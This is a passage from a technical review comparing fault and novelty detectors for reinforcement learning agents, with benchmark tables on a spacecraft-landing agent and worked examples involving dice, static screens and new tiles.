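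### Comparisons of many detectors

Until recently, few studies compared the scores on the same agents. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a spacecraft. It introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run, including noisy sensors, delayed observations and a stuck engine control.

Mittag and colleagues also corrected a flaw in earlier tests. Scores often drift upward during a normal run, so comparing scores before and after a fault can make drift look like detection. They compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal run from the same start. One detector, which measures how quickly nearby paths diverge, had appeared to rank 90% of pairs correctly, but with the new comparison it ranked only 54% correctly, which is close to guessing.

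The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. The third column is the share of normal steps that would set off an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses each detector's own threshold and can't exceed 334 steps.

| Detector | Pairs ranked correctly | Normal steps flagged | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest sampled prediction (PEDM) | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
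| Statistics of recent observations | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Accumulated deviations (CUSUM) | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

Ensemble disagreement probably did worse than PEDM because it doesn't use the outcome of an action. It can detect a fault that changes the outcome only after the spacecraft has reached an unusual state. The result is weak evidence about how the ensemble would handle a new tile, which it might flag before the agent moves.

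PEDM samples many predictions from an ensemble of probabilistic models, and its score is the distance from the actual outcome to the closest prediction. This allows for noise when the outcome is simple. With 100 sampled predictions of a familiar die, at least one will almost certainly match the roll, making the score zero. The static screen has too many possible frames for this to work. Even the closest of 100 random frames will typically differ from the actual frame in more than a third of its pixels.

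The false-alarm figures here are shares of steps. At ten steps per second, ensemble disagreement would flag about 23,000 normal steps an hour. No operator would accept that many alarms, but the detector doesn't need to catch 95% of faulty steps. A fault that lasts for hundreds of steps gives it many chances to catch the fault, so a much higher threshold may be enough.

### The benefit of averaging

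In a larger comparison, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their own detector combines two models, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards from it. It ranked 95.8% of pairs correctly. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones.

A simpler version without the backward model did about as well and detected faults sooner, so they recommend it. It measures how far the Shannon surprise at each step lies from its usual value at that point in a run, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. On faults of medium severity, extending the average from one step to 20 raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by four percentage points, and comparing the surprise with its usual level at the same step added about one point.

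This procedure can detect the swapped die, which most other scores miss. Suppose the die rolls at every step and the model always predicts 3.5. The squared error then differs from its usual average by 1.34 standard deviations for a one or six, 0.27 for a two or five, and 1.07 for a three or four. Averaged over 20 fair rolls, this difference is usually about 0.89, and it exceeds about 1.13 in 1% of cases. If the new die always shows six, the 20-roll average typically passes 1.13 after eleven rolls of the new die.

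However, the detector's success depends on which number the new die always shows. If the die always shows three, the average settles at 1.07 and the detector misses it. If it always shows two, the average falls to 0.27. A detector that also responded to unusually low averages would catch the die that always shows two.

Comparing with the usual level also works best for noise that comes at the same point in every run. If the robot passes the static screen at unpredictable times, the usual level reflects steps both with and without static, so the screen can still raise the score.

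### The missing test

The simulators in these comparisons are largely deterministic once a run has started. Mittag and colleagues' normal landing runs, for example, were exactly repeatable. In none of the comparisons did researchers deliberately add a die or a screen of static to the normal states and report the false alarms there. Zhang's power grid comes closer, because its normal conditions are random, but the randomness is mostly in supply, demand and price rather than in endless new images.

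The evidence about familiar noise therefore comes mainly from curious agents, whose models keep learning. The table below combines this evidence with the worked examples. It assumes that the model has had plenty of training on familiar states and, for every signal except learning progress, is frozen. The correct result is "Quiet" in the first three columns and an alarm in the last two.

An asterisk marks an entry where experiments measured a close counterpart. The counterparts were random pairs of digits for the die, random images or numbers for the screen, randomly repeated actions for the weather, new objects or surroundings for the tile, and familiar images in the wrong sequence for the swapped die. The other entries come from reasoning.

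| Signal | Familiar die | Static screen | Weather | New tile | Swapped die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | False alarms* | False alarms* | False alarms* | Alarm if the model mispredicts it | Mostly missed |
| Error divided by predicted noise | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Depends on the noise predicted there | Missed |
| Surprise averaged over 20 steps | Quiet | Quiet if always in view | Quiet | Alarm if the error is large enough | Alarm after about eleven sixes |
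| Ensemble disagreement | Quiet after enough training* | Quiet after long training* | Quiet after long training* | Alarm before the step if the models extrapolate differently* | Missed |
| Random network distillation | Quiet | False alarms for a long time* | Quiet* | Alarm on sight if it looks different* | Missed* |
| Bayesian surprise about parameters | Quiet | Quiet after long training* | Quiet after very long training | Alarm after the step if the model was uncertain | Missed unless the model allows for a swap |
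| Bayesian surprise about the code | False alarms if the code records the face | Quiet if the code omits the noise* | False alarms if the code records the rain | Alarm on sight if the code records it | Missed |
| World-model bound | Quiet if the history helps enough | Depends on the accuracy of the image-only prediction | Quiet if the history helps enough | Alarm on sight if the code records it* | Missed unless the history reacts |
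| Learning progress | Quiet when averaged* | Quiet* | Quiet when averaged | Alarm only after training on it | Alarm only after training on it |
| Evidential uncertainty (regression) | False alarms possible | False alarms possible | Unreliable | Unreliable* | Missed |
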